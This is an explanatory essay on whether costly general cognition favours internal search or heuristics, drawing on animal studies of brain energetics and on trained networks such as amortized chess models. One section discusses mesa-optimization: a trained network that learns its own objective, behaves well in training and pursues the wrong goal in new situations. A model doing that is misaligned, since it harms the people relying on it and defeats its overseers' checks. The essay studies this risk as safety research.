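# Costly general cognition in evolution and the likelihood of learned internal search

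## Internal search, heuristics and why their costs matter

An animal or a machine can choose an action by following a simple rule that leads straight from the situation to a response, or by considering several possible actions, estimating where each would lead and taking the best. Considering alternatives works better in situations that no rule covers, but it takes time and needs a larger brain or more computation. Biologists have measured many of these demands and worked out some of the conditions under which animals evolve the more demanding way of choosing. Researchers in artificial intelligence face a similar question about whether training neural networks under limited computing power tends to produce networks that search for the best way to reach a goal, or networks that amount to a large collection of rules of thumb.

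Mice do something like both when they flee. Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, let mice explore a circular platform for 20 minutes with an obstacle between the danger zone and a shelter. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and played a threatening sound. In 42% of the 26 escapes on the left side, the mice still headed for where the obstacle's edge had been, although the direct path to the shelter was now open.

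In a related experiment, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022, *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*) gave mice two runways to a shelter. When the runways were equally long, the mice used each about half the time. When one was more than twice as long as the other, they took the short one in 83% of escapes. They preferred the short runway from the first threat, after about 11 minutes of exploring, and their first movements already showed which runway they would take. When the experimenters swapped the long and short sides and let the mice explore again, the mice preferred the new short side.

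Neither case is purely internal search or purely a heuristic. Mice that heard the sound close to the shelter ignored the old obstacle edge and ran straight home, so Shamash and colleagues conclude that the animals had stored a place on a mental map and were not just repeating a movement. The mice that chose between runways seem to have relied on an inborn rule of thumb that favours short paths and paths that point towards the shelter. When two runways had the same length, 69% of escapes followed the one that started at the smaller angle to the shelter, although this saved no time.

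*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes the same contrast inside an artificial network trained on small mazes. The network had to return to a reward as often as it could within 20 seconds of simulated time. At each turn it could take a step, which took 400 milliseconds, or first simulate a route of up to eight steps, which took 120. The network became more likely to take a simulated route's first step if the route reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't. The researchers built in the ability to simulate, but the network had to learn when to use it. After training, it simulated on about 30% of its turns, mostly early in a run and far from the goal, and otherwise moved immediately. It did worse when the researchers blocked the simulations, or when they kept the number of simulations the same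 but shuffled their timing.

### From fixed rules to full search

A system performs *internal search* when it internally generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them against some criterion and acts on the best. A *heuristic* is a rule that takes little computation and maps a situation to a response without comparing alternatives. *Planning* is internal search over sequences of future actions, using predictions of their consequences.

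A *habit* is an action that the system chooses from stored past success, without predicting outcomes at the time of choice. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026) describes psychologists' standard test for habits. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and checks whether the animal keeps pressing. An animal that predicts the food presses less. After very long training, an animal may press as much as before, because the lever has acquired a value that no longer depends on what it delivers.

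Planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step. A chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 sequences of two moves and 810,000 of four. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* notes that the computation required grows exponentially with planning depth, which rules out exhaustive planning in all but the smallest environments.

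One way round this is *amortisation*, which means doing the computation once, in learning or evolution, so that later responses are fast and need no search. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* compares it to a satellite navigation device that plans a route on the first trip and replays it on later ones. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger case in chess. The team took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in them by search, at 50 milliseconds a move, which took about 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the engine's evaluations. To play, a short program has the network score each legal move and picks the one with the highest score. Nothing outside the network looks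 further ahead than that, yet the system reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level.

It did not match its teacher. In a tournament among chess programs the network rated 2299 and the searching engine 2711. Some loss of this kind is usual when one learned mapping replaces a fresh calculation for each case, and statisticians call it the amortisation gap, a term that *Everything Is Prediction* explains. Two other programs in the same tournament show what search adds to a network that already plays well:

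| Program | Value network alone | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

In each case, search added more than 400 rating points. A network that plays well without an outside search routine may still have learned to do some lookahead internally, and we can't tell from the ratings whether it has.

Between pure habit and full planning there are many intermediate positions, and a formula from Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, puts them on one scale. A decision-maker simulates the first k steps after an action and then stops and trusts a stored value for everything beyond:

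Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏH(s′, a′)

Q is the estimated worth of action a in situation s, the r terms are the rewards predicted for each simulated step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. H is the habit value, learned from experience, of the next action a′ in the situation s′ where the simulation stops. With k = 0 the choice depends only on the habit value, and as k grows it approaches pure planning. Thirty people played a three-step game to test this. Half had 2 seconds for each choice and half had 700 milliseconds. The group with less time planned less deeply and relied more on habit values, but neither group relied on habit alone for its first choice.

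Some procedures are hard to place even on that scale. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines a small network that solves mazes by passing its data through the same block of layers many times. On 98.8% of some 143,000 test mazes, its output agreed with dead-end filling, a method that closes off every dead end, then any new dead ends this creates, until only the route is left. Dead-end filling takes many steps and works on large mazes as well as small ones, yet it never compares one route with another. The network was trained only on 9×9 mazes but solved every test maze up to 99×99, given enough repetitions. However, it had learned the method only approximately. Its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the starting square had more than one exit, a case that dead-end filling handles easily.

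A system can also pursue a target without search. A thermostat senses that a room is too cold and switches on the heating without comparing alternatives. The essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes "selection", in which a process tries out options and keeps the best, from "control", in which a system gets only one attempt and corrects its course along the way. The essay likens plants to very complex thermostats. A guided missile may even have a simple model of where its target is going and still steer by formula. A chess program is a controller because every move in the game counts, but it contains a selection process.

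### What training selects, and why the difference matters

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with more or less random parameters and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. *Gradient descent* calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it, and repeats. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million such steps, using 4,096 examples in each.

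A *forward pass*, one run of a network from input to output, has a fixed number of serial steps. The large chess network has 16 layers, so an obvious recapture and a deep sacrifice get the same 16 stages of processing. A network gets more steps only by running again. The maze solver does this by repeating its block of layers, and a language model can do it by writing out intermediate reasoning, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. A trained model's *inference budget* is the computation it may use to produce an answer. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) describes leading models that solve picture mazes by listing paths step by step over thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which they write) and give up when the path is too long for the budget.

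In evolution, genetic variants spread when their carriers leave more offspring, without any calculation of gradients. Like training, evolution selects systems by how well they perform, not by how they arrive at their behaviour. A rule and a search that give the same results will therefore do equally well, apart from any penalties for the resources they use. Evolution and training penalise the use of different resources.

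*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what follows if training happens to produce a system that searches. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches through parameters. If the trained network also searches internally for options that score high on an objective of its own, it is a second optimizer, called a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the training objective.

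Humans are the usual example. Evolution favoured whatever spread genes, and for most organisms that meant built-in responses. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) describes a hypothetical insect that mates with anything bearing a red dot. In humans, evolution produced drives such as hunger and lust, together with a brain that works out how to satisfy them in circumstances their ancestors never met. For most of human history, sex led to children often enough for the drive to stand in for reproduction. Contraception lets people satisfy the drive without reproducing, and many do. They search competently for something other than what evolution selected them for. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. It still shows that a process selecting only on results can produce a searcher whose aims differ from the criterion it was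 selected on, but not how often that happens or whether gradient descent does it.

Their example for a network is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to the furniture. Safety researchers worry more about a capable agent with the wrong goal than about an incompetent one, because the capable agent can do far more damage.

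A network's behaviour in training cannot show whether it is searching. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger pointed out that a model with an internal objective and a model with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically on the training data but very differently in new situations. Animal researchers have the same difficulty. Pereira and colleagues warn that much behaviour that looks like planning could come from simpler strategies, so they made their mice find new goals from new starting points on every trial.

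Researchers disagree about how much the distinction between internal search and heuristics matters. *Selection vs Control* argues that a powerful controller with no internal search could also push hard towards a bad outcome, though not by planning a betrayal. Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing a goal coherently. That seems right, so internal search is a reason for concern, but its absence does not guarantee safety.

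### Five costs

Selection by results can produce either search or rules, so their costs could determine which one develops. Five costs recur in biology and machine learning.

| Cost | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity cost | What it costs to build and maintain a brain or network, whether or not it is in use | Brain tissue consumes energy while the animal sleeps |
| Running cost | The extra energy or computation that a particular piece of thinking takes | A language model writes thousands of tokens to get through one maze |
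| Time cost | What the system loses because the world moves on while it deliberates | A mouse that stops to compare routes gives the predator time to close in |
| Opportunity cost | The value of the other computations that the same neurons, layers or seconds could have performed | If 4 of a chess network's 16 layers look ahead, 12 remain for judging the position |
| Description length | The number of bits needed to specify a program or policy | "Try each move and keep the best" fits in a few lines; a list of replies to every chess position fits on no computer |

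These costs can change independently. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reports a maze solver that trained with 30 repetitions of its recurrent block and then solved a very large maze with 10,000. Its parameters, and so its capacity cost and description length, stayed the same while its running cost rose more than three-hundredfold.

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the value of the time and other resources that thinking uses. Further thinking is worthwhile when this value is positive. In Jensen and colleagues' maze task, simulating a route takes 120 milliseconds and moving one step takes 400, so a simulation that saves even one step on average saves more than three times as much time as it takes. Near the goal, simulating can rarely save a step, and the network mostly moved without doing so.

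Running cost and time cost therefore seem to favour heuristics wherever situations repeat, and *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* treats habit formation as a way for an organism to save energy. Description length may favour search, since one short search procedure can replace many separate rules. It is less clear which of the two capacity cost favours, because a model of the world and a large stock of heuristics both take up room. Which of these costs does a training run actually impose on a network?

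## What a large brain costs an animal to build and keep

An animal's brain uses energy continuously, even at rest. A man weighing 65 kg uses about 91 watts at complete rest. His brain makes up 2% of his weight but uses about 16% of that energy, or 20% by other estimates. *From fossils to mind* reports that when a child's brain is forming connections fastest, it uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy. These figures do not include any extra energy used for particular acts of thinking.

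Biologists have argued since the 1990s about where a lineage that evolves a larger brain gets this energy. The answer affects which animals can sustain a large brain, and these may not be the animals that would benefit most from one.

### Less gut, more brain

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis* in 1995 to explain why mammals with large brains for their size do not also have a high basal metabolic rate (the rate at which an animal uses energy at rest) for their size. A human brain weighs about 1 kg more than the brain of an average mammal of the same body weight, and it uses 14.6 watts instead of 3. Yet the human body as a whole uses about as much energy as that mammal's, so some other part of it must use less.

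Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, gives the figures for a 65 kg man:

| Organ | Mass (kg) | Share of body mass | Watts per kg | Total watts | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 2.0% | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16.1% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 1.7% | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.8% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 2.2% | 12.2 | 17.1 | 18.9% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 0.5% | 32.3 | 9.7 | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 0.5% | 23.3 | 7.0 | 7.7% |
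| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 41.5% | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.9% |

The brain does not use an unusually large amount of energy for an internal organ. The heart uses almost three times as much per kilogram. The five organs at the top of the table make up less than 7% of the body's mass but use 68% of its resting energy.

Aiello and Wheeler then compared each human organ with the organ they would expect in a typical primate of human weight. The heart and kidneys were about the expected size. The brain was 850 g too heavy and the gut 781 g too light, only about 60% of its expected mass. In energy terms the two differences cancel:

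Extra brain: 0.850 kg × 11.2 W/kg ≈ 9.5 W

Missing gut: 0.781 kg × 12.2 W/kg ≈ 9.5 W

Other tissues could not easily have supplied the energy saving. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that 19 kg of it, 70% of the total, would have to be replaced with tissue that uses none to save enough. The heart has to be big enough to pump blood round the body, the kidneys have to be big enough to concentrate urine, and the liver stores the glucose the brain depends on. The size of the gut varies with diet, because digesting leaves requires large fermenting chambers and digesting sugary fruit, oily seeds and meat doesn't. An ancestor that moved to richer food could therefore manage with a smaller gut.

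Fossils fit reasonably well with the idea that larger brains evolved alongside smaller guts. *Homo ergaster*, which appeared shortly after 2 million years ago, had a braincase of just over 800 cubic centimetres, about 70% larger than the average for the earlier australopithecines. It also had a barrel-shaped chest and a narrower abdomen, which left less room for intestines. Among 18 living primate species, Aiello and Wheeler found that those with relatively large brains tended to have relatively small guts (a correlation of −0.69).

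The data can't support an exact match at 9.5 watts, because the "expected" organ sizes come from lines fitted through only 26 species for the brain and 22 for the gut. Aiello described better food as a "prime releaser", which removes a limit on brain size, but not necessarily the "prime mover" that makes a larger brain worth having. Candidates for the prime mover include group living and social manoeuvring.

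### Other ways to pay

Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik widened the idea in *The Expensive Brain* (2009). Under their *expensive-brain hypothesis*, an animal can meet the energy needs of a larger brain by taking in more energy, by using less on other functions such as digestion, locomotion, growth or reproduction, or by doing both.

Humans seem to have used the first method more than Aiello and Wheeler supposed. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) compared the total daily energy use of humans and great apes, adjusting for body size and physical activity. Humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. The 400 kilocalories a day are about 19 watts, twice what the extra brain tissue uses in Aiello's calculation. Much of the difference was in basal metabolism. Humans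 may still have an ordinary metabolic rate for a mammal, since the study compared them only with apes, but a human ancestor that started with an ape's energy use could have fuelled a larger brain through this increase and would not have needed to shrink its gut.

Parents also supply some of the energy a large brain needs. Robert Martin's maternal energy hypothesis focuses on the energy a mother provides while her offspring's brain develops, up to weaning. Martin and Isler update the hypothesis in *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*. In 2009, Isler and van Schaik also linked larger brains to larger newborns, in what was then the largest comparison of mammals.

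If a clever brain is useful to almost every animal, differences in brain size may depend mainly on which animals can supply the energy to grow and maintain one. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that this could account for most of the variation among living primates. If so, a species' small brain would be weak evidence about whether its environment rewards flexible thinking.

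The broader hypothesis is hard to refute. If an animal can fuel a larger brain by diverting energy from any other tissue or from its offspring, or by getting extra food, then the absence of one particular trade-off is never evidence against the hypothesis.

### Looking for the trade-off across species

The narrower claim about guts is easier to test, and evidence from mammals does not support it. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared brain and organ masses in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After removing the effect of body fat from its measure of body size, it found no sign that species with larger brains had smaller guts. In a commentary on the result, *Big brains explained*, Potts (2011) described the typical trade-off in mammals as one between brain size and fat reserves. Both can protect an animal from starvation,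 because fat sustains it through a shortage and a good brain may help it find food during one.

Aiello said in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* that the new data were a significant improvement on those available in 1995. The anthropologist Jack Baker objected in the same article that the original hypothesis was specifically about human origins. That is fair, but the hypothesis relied on a pattern across living primates as evidence, and the pattern did not hold in the larger sample.

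In *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) reported a different result for cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika, which differ greatly in diet and gut length. Across 490 fish of 54 species, those with longer guts had smaller brains, even after the researchers allowed for diet, body mass and shared ancestry. Larger-brained species also laid larger eggs and cared for their young for longer, although they did not lay fewer eggs. The association between gut length and brain size was slight. The fitted slope of −0.013 on logarithmic scales means that doubling gut length goes with a brain about 1% smaller.

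Toads do not clearly show the pattern, though there is reason to expect a stronger effect in cold-blooded animals. Cold-blooded animals' brain tissue needs about as much energy as a mammal's, but their whole bodies use less than a tenth as much, so each gram of brain takes a larger share of the energy budget. In *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) dissected Minshan toads from three sites on the Tibetan Plateau, between 2,594 and 3,441 metres. Toads with relatively large brains also had relatively large guts, livers, kidneys, lungs and testes. The only trade-off was between brain and ovaries in females from the middle site. This result may be due to chance, because the team compared the brain with seven organs at each site, and one of 21 comparisons is likely to cross the usual threshold of significance by luck.

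Positive correlations like these can occur even if growing one organ leaves fewer resources for the others. Households with high incomes often have both a larger house and a larger car, even though money spent on the house can't be spent on the car. Similarly, a toad that eats well can grow larger organs throughout its body. A comparison reveals a trade-off only if the individuals or species have similar total resources, and researchers rarely know whether they do.

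Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, tried to address these problems in humans. They scanned 70 healthy women of South Asian ancestry and used several measurements to estimate how much each body had invested in its brain and in lean tissue. Their method looks for variables that predict investment in the brain but should be unrelated to the errors in the rest of the model, which guards against hidden common causes and against mistaking effect for cause. The estimated effect of brain investment was −0.41 on lean tissue and −0.56 on fat, consistent with a trade-off. But the 95% intervals ran from −1.13 to 0.23 and from −2.46 to 2.28, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a positive one. The researchers left the gut out of the analysis because its movement blurs scans,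 so the original hypothesis remains untested within humans.

Nearly all of these studies weigh or measure organs and infer how much energy they use. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, measured energy use directly in intact brains removed from workers of 11 species. The brain used 38% of resting energy in the species with the smallest workers and 6% in the species with the largest. Smaller ants had larger brains relative to their bodies, and each milligram of brain used more energy. Brain tissue also used less energy per milligram in the more recently evolved species, which suggests that selection can reduce a brain's energy use without shrinking it. Species with larger colonies, and presumably more complicated social lives, did not have brains that used more energy once the researchers accounted for body size.

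### Guppies bred for brain size

A breeding experiment can show what else changes when researchers select for one trait, which comparisons across species cannot. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues described such an experiment in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013). They started with three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs, all descended from wild guppies from Trinidad.

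Because a guppy's brain can't be weighed while the fish is alive, the team let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents and weighing their brains. They scored each brain by how far its weight was above or below that expected for the fish's length, then added the two parents' scores. Offspring of the highest-scoring pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained line. The team did this with three starting populations, making six lines, so a difference between large- and small-brained lines that appeared in all three populations would be unlikely to result from chance.

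After two generations the large-brained fish had brains about 9% larger than the small-brained ones. The team then tested how well the fish could learn to find food using the number of symbols on display. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but the males showed no such difference. Large-brained fish of both sexes had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and the large-brained lines had about 19% fewer offspring.

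That reduction in brood size is very large for a 9% difference in brain size. If it were the only disadvantage, each young fish in the large-brained lines would need about a 23% higher chance of surviving to breed than its small-brained rivals to make up for it. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females did survive better when the fish lived with predators, but large-brained males again had no advantage.

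*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* found that large-brained guppies did not compensate for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently, and that the females grew more slowly in their first 10 weeks.

Sue Healy and Candy Rowe, who study animal cognition, disputed that the learning result showed a benefit of larger brains. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended it. A fish can do well in a food task because it is hungrier or calmer than others, without learning any better. Hunger seems an unlikely explanation here, since the later growth study found the two kinds of guppy equally ready to feed. Males benefit too. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned a route through a maze faster than small-brained ones when the reward at the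 end was a female. The earlier food task may have suited females better.

In guppies, a larger brain improves learning but reduces gut size and the number of offspring, even with no change of diet. The experiment is the best evidence for the brain-gut trade-off, but it covers only one small fish species. Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that the conclusion might not extend beyond guppies, and asked for similar work on mammals such as mice.

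### Mice that learned better with ordinary brains

By 2004, biologists at the University of Białystok had bred one line of mice for a high basal metabolic rate and another for a low one, without selecting for brain size. The two lines came to differ in metabolic rate by about 40%, and after 31 generations the high-metabolism mice had small intestines 34% larger and kidneys 31% larger than the low-metabolism mice, according to *Determinants of intra-specific variation in basal metabolic rate*.

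Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, tested these mice in cages that recorded each animal automatically. In one corner, a mouse could open a door to either of two water bottles by poking its nose into a hole. When the experimenters replaced the water in one bottle with sugar solution, all the mice went to that bottle more often, but the high-metabolism mice increased their visits fastest. They didn't drink more of the solution or move around the cage more, so greater thirst or restlessness does not explain the difference. When the experimenters put bitter quinine in a bottle that the mice had preferred, only the high-metabolism mice cut their visits significantly.

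In another test, Goncerzewicz and colleagues gave mice electric shocks in a new cage and put them back in it the next day. The low-metabolism mice stopped freezing in fear sooner than the others. The researchers count this as poorer performance, but a mouse may also stop freezing because it has quickly learned that the shocks are over.

The brains of the high-metabolism mice were no larger. Their guts were bigger, the opposite of what the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts. This fits the other half of the expensive-brain hypothesis, in which the animal takes in more energy. Connections in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, did change in how strongly they responded to repeated stimulation. Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, found that the hippocampus was of normal size but had more of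 an enzyme that marks energy use. Its neurons were also more densely packed than in unselected mice, though not significantly more than in the low-metabolism line.

One important weakness of this evidence, compared with the guppy evidence, is that there was only one high line and one low line, so a chance shift in gene frequencies could have made one of them better at learning. The team calculated that chance alone would probably not produce so large a difference in the hippocampal response, but several of the later results only just reach statistical significance. If the finding holds up, better learning in a mammal can require higher energy use per gram, which weighing would not detect.

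### A model that charges for brain tissue

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes Mauricio González-Forero's simulation of early humans, in which each female divides her energy between brain tissue, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills. These skills help her obtain food, which gives her more energy to divide. Genes control how much energy goes into the growth of each tissue at each age.

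The price of brain tissue comes from measurements. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, charges 313 megajoules per kilogram per year for upkeep, which is about 10 watts per kilogram and close to Aiello's figure. The rest of the body costs about a tenth as much. Half of the brain's energy supports skills, and remembering one terabyte of skill costs 50 megajoules a year. In an adult who has stopped learning, the energy available for skills must equal the cost of remembering them:

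0.5 × 313 × brain mass = 50 × skill

A 1.3 kg brain can therefore maintain about 4 terabytes of skill, and doubling the brain doubles the skill.

Whether large brains evolve depends on the problems the females face. In an earlier version of the model, *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, human-sized brains and bodies evolved when 60% of the challenges pitted an individual alone against the environment, 30% were cooperative and 10% set one group against another. Cooperation alone made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on a partner's brain instead of spending energy on a larger one of her own. Competition between individuals could start an arms race, but given the energy brain tissue requires, the race did not settle at human-sized brains and bodies. The simulated brains also stayed much smaller if additional skill soon stopped bringing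 in more food, and González-Forero suggests that accumulated culture may have given human ancestors always more to learn.

The 2024 version adds the claim that selection never favoured large brains directly. In the simulation, selection favours only mature ovarian follicles, which determine fertility. Genes that build a large brain in childhood lead to more skill, more energy and so more follicles later in life, and larger brains evolve as a by-product.

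This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. In the model, every female has the same chance of survival at every age, whatever her brain is like, and fertility depends only on follicles. A brain that helped her escape predators would therefore bring no direct advantage. The finding about returns to learning seems more useful, because it identifies a condition under which the benefits of a large brain outweigh the resources needed to build and keep it. However, the Białystok mice are a reason to doubt the assumption that skill rises in proportion to brain mass.

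### What brain size cannot tell us

Researchers have correlated brain size across species with diet, group size, social learning and variable climates. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that such a correlation doesn't show what selected for larger brains. Living in large groups might favour large brains, but large brains that evolved for some other reason might make large groups possible. Something else, such as a rich food supply, could produce both.

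Brain size is also an imprecise measure of intelligence. Among primates it predicts performance in a variety of cognitive tests fairly well. But van Schaik and Song (2023) note that brains also tend to be larger in animals that process more sensory information or control their movements more precisely. Fish that sense electric fields need a lot of brain tissue to do so, and in lizards brain size correlates with the number of legs. Two brains of equal weight can therefore differ widely in what they do. They can also differ widely in how much energy they use, because neurons and energy use are unevenly distributed across brain regions. In humans the cerebellum has about 80% of the neurons but uses only about 10% of the brain's energy, while the cerebral cortex has about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60% of the energy.

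These experiments are even weaker evidence about the drawbacks of planning. The guppies learned which symbols meant food and which way led to a mate, and the mice learned which bottle held sugar. An animal can do all of this by habit, and none of the experiments made the reward unappealing after training, which would have tested whether the animals were acting by habit. The experiments measured the drawbacks of faster learning, and the animals could have learned faster without comparing possible futures.

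## What it costs to think, learn and remember

Neurons signal by letting charged atoms, called ions, flow through their membranes. Molecular pumps push sodium ions out of each cell, which maintains a voltage across the membrane even when the neuron is silent. When the neuron sends a signal, channels open, sodium rushes back in, and a brief electrical pulse called a *spike* travels down the cell's output fibre. The fibre leads to thousands of synapses, junctions with other neurons, where the spike triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate. Glutamate opens channels in the receiving neurons, and sodium flows into them too. The pumps must then push all this sodium out again. They use one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions, and this pumping takes most of the energy used for signalling.

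Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how much energy each step takes in rodents. Grey matter is the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, later revised the estimates for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer:

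| Share of signalling energy | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receiving signals at synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Recycling transmitter | 3% | 4% |

The first budget relied on old measurements from the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which lets in about four times as much sodium per spike as it needs. Neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 24% more than they need. Spikes therefore take less energy than Attwell and Laughlin thought, and synapses take a larger share of the total.

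Neither column includes housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out proteins. Howarth and colleagues estimate that housekeeping uses 25% of the energy in rodent grey matter, while older measurements gave about 50% for the whole brain. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that signalling uses 18% of the energy in white matter, the long-distance wiring between brain regions. The other 82% goes to housekeeping and to keeping the wiring ready to carry a signal.

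### How many neurons can be active at once

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how many spikes the human cortex can sustain. Human neurons are larger than a rat's and have more synapses, so each spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. From the glucose it takes up, the human cortex can make about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute. Upkeep and resting voltages use most of them and leave about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for pumping out the sodium that spikes let in. This pumping accounts for 2.2 billion of the 2.4 billion molecules per spike, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the average neuron can fire at a rate of

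3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

That is one spike every six seconds. In monkeys performing a task, the neurons involved can briefly fire up to 100 times a second. Lennie counted 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. At that rate the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to signal strongly at any moment, and only if all the others are silent.

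The exact fraction is uncertain. When Lennie chose every assumption to make spikes use less energy, the average rate rose to 0.94 spikes a second, or about one strongly active neuron in 53. The correction by Howarth and colleagues also applies to Lennie's estimate, because his method followed Attwell and Laughlin's. It affects only the energy used to carry a spike along the cell, and scaling that part down gives about one neuron in 230. For rodents, Attwell and Laughlin predicted that up to 15% of neurons would be active at once. By all of these estimates, most of the cortex is quiet most of the time.

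The brain could not supply enough energy for much more activity. Lennie calculates that if human cortical neurons fired 1.8 times a second on average, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. The brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental activity, so energy has to move to the regions that need it. Local changes in blood flow make this possible, and brain scanners detect those changes. Lennie also suggests that the energy limit helps explain why animals need selective attention. If 3% of the neurons in each working region signalled strongly, less than 10% of the cortex could work at the same time.

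### Five per cent more than rest

Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies of the brain's energy use and concluded that a goal-directed task raises it only about 5% above its resting level, even though spikes take so much energy. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains are expensive, but cognition is often cheap*, reviewed measurements of both brains and whole bodies and found that the increase is usually very small or undetectable. *The restless brain* points out that Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues had observed the same thing more than half a century earlier, but that other researchers rarely cite them.

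The human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy, so a 5% increase in the brain is a 1% increase for the body:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

Larger changes do occur within the brain. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that a region a task relies on may use up to 50% more energy than before, but other regions often use less. These include the default mode network, a set of regions most active when people let their minds wander. The few studies that measured the whole brain found anything from no significant change to an increase of about 10%.

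Measurements of the whole body also capture any energy used by muscles or by a racing heart. Reading in a chair uses the same energy as just sitting there, or slightly more. Walking slowly uses twice as much energy as lying still. When researchers measured professional chess players during a match in the laboratory, the players did not use significantly more energy than when sitting at rest, contrary to the popular belief that they burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. Some players do seem to lose weight at tournaments, but stress is a more likely reason than thinking.

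Part of the explanation is that the brain stays active at rest. Muscles can relax almost completely, but most neurons in a mammal's sensory regions keep firing even when there is nothing to sense. The cells may need some of this firing to stay healthy, since it seems to prevent toxic forms of oxygen from building up. A person who stops working on a crossword starts remembering or daydreaming instead. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka conclude that a mammal saves little energy by refraining from thought. This would help explain why animals explore and play without any immediate reward, since neurons that would fire anyway may as well be used to gather information.

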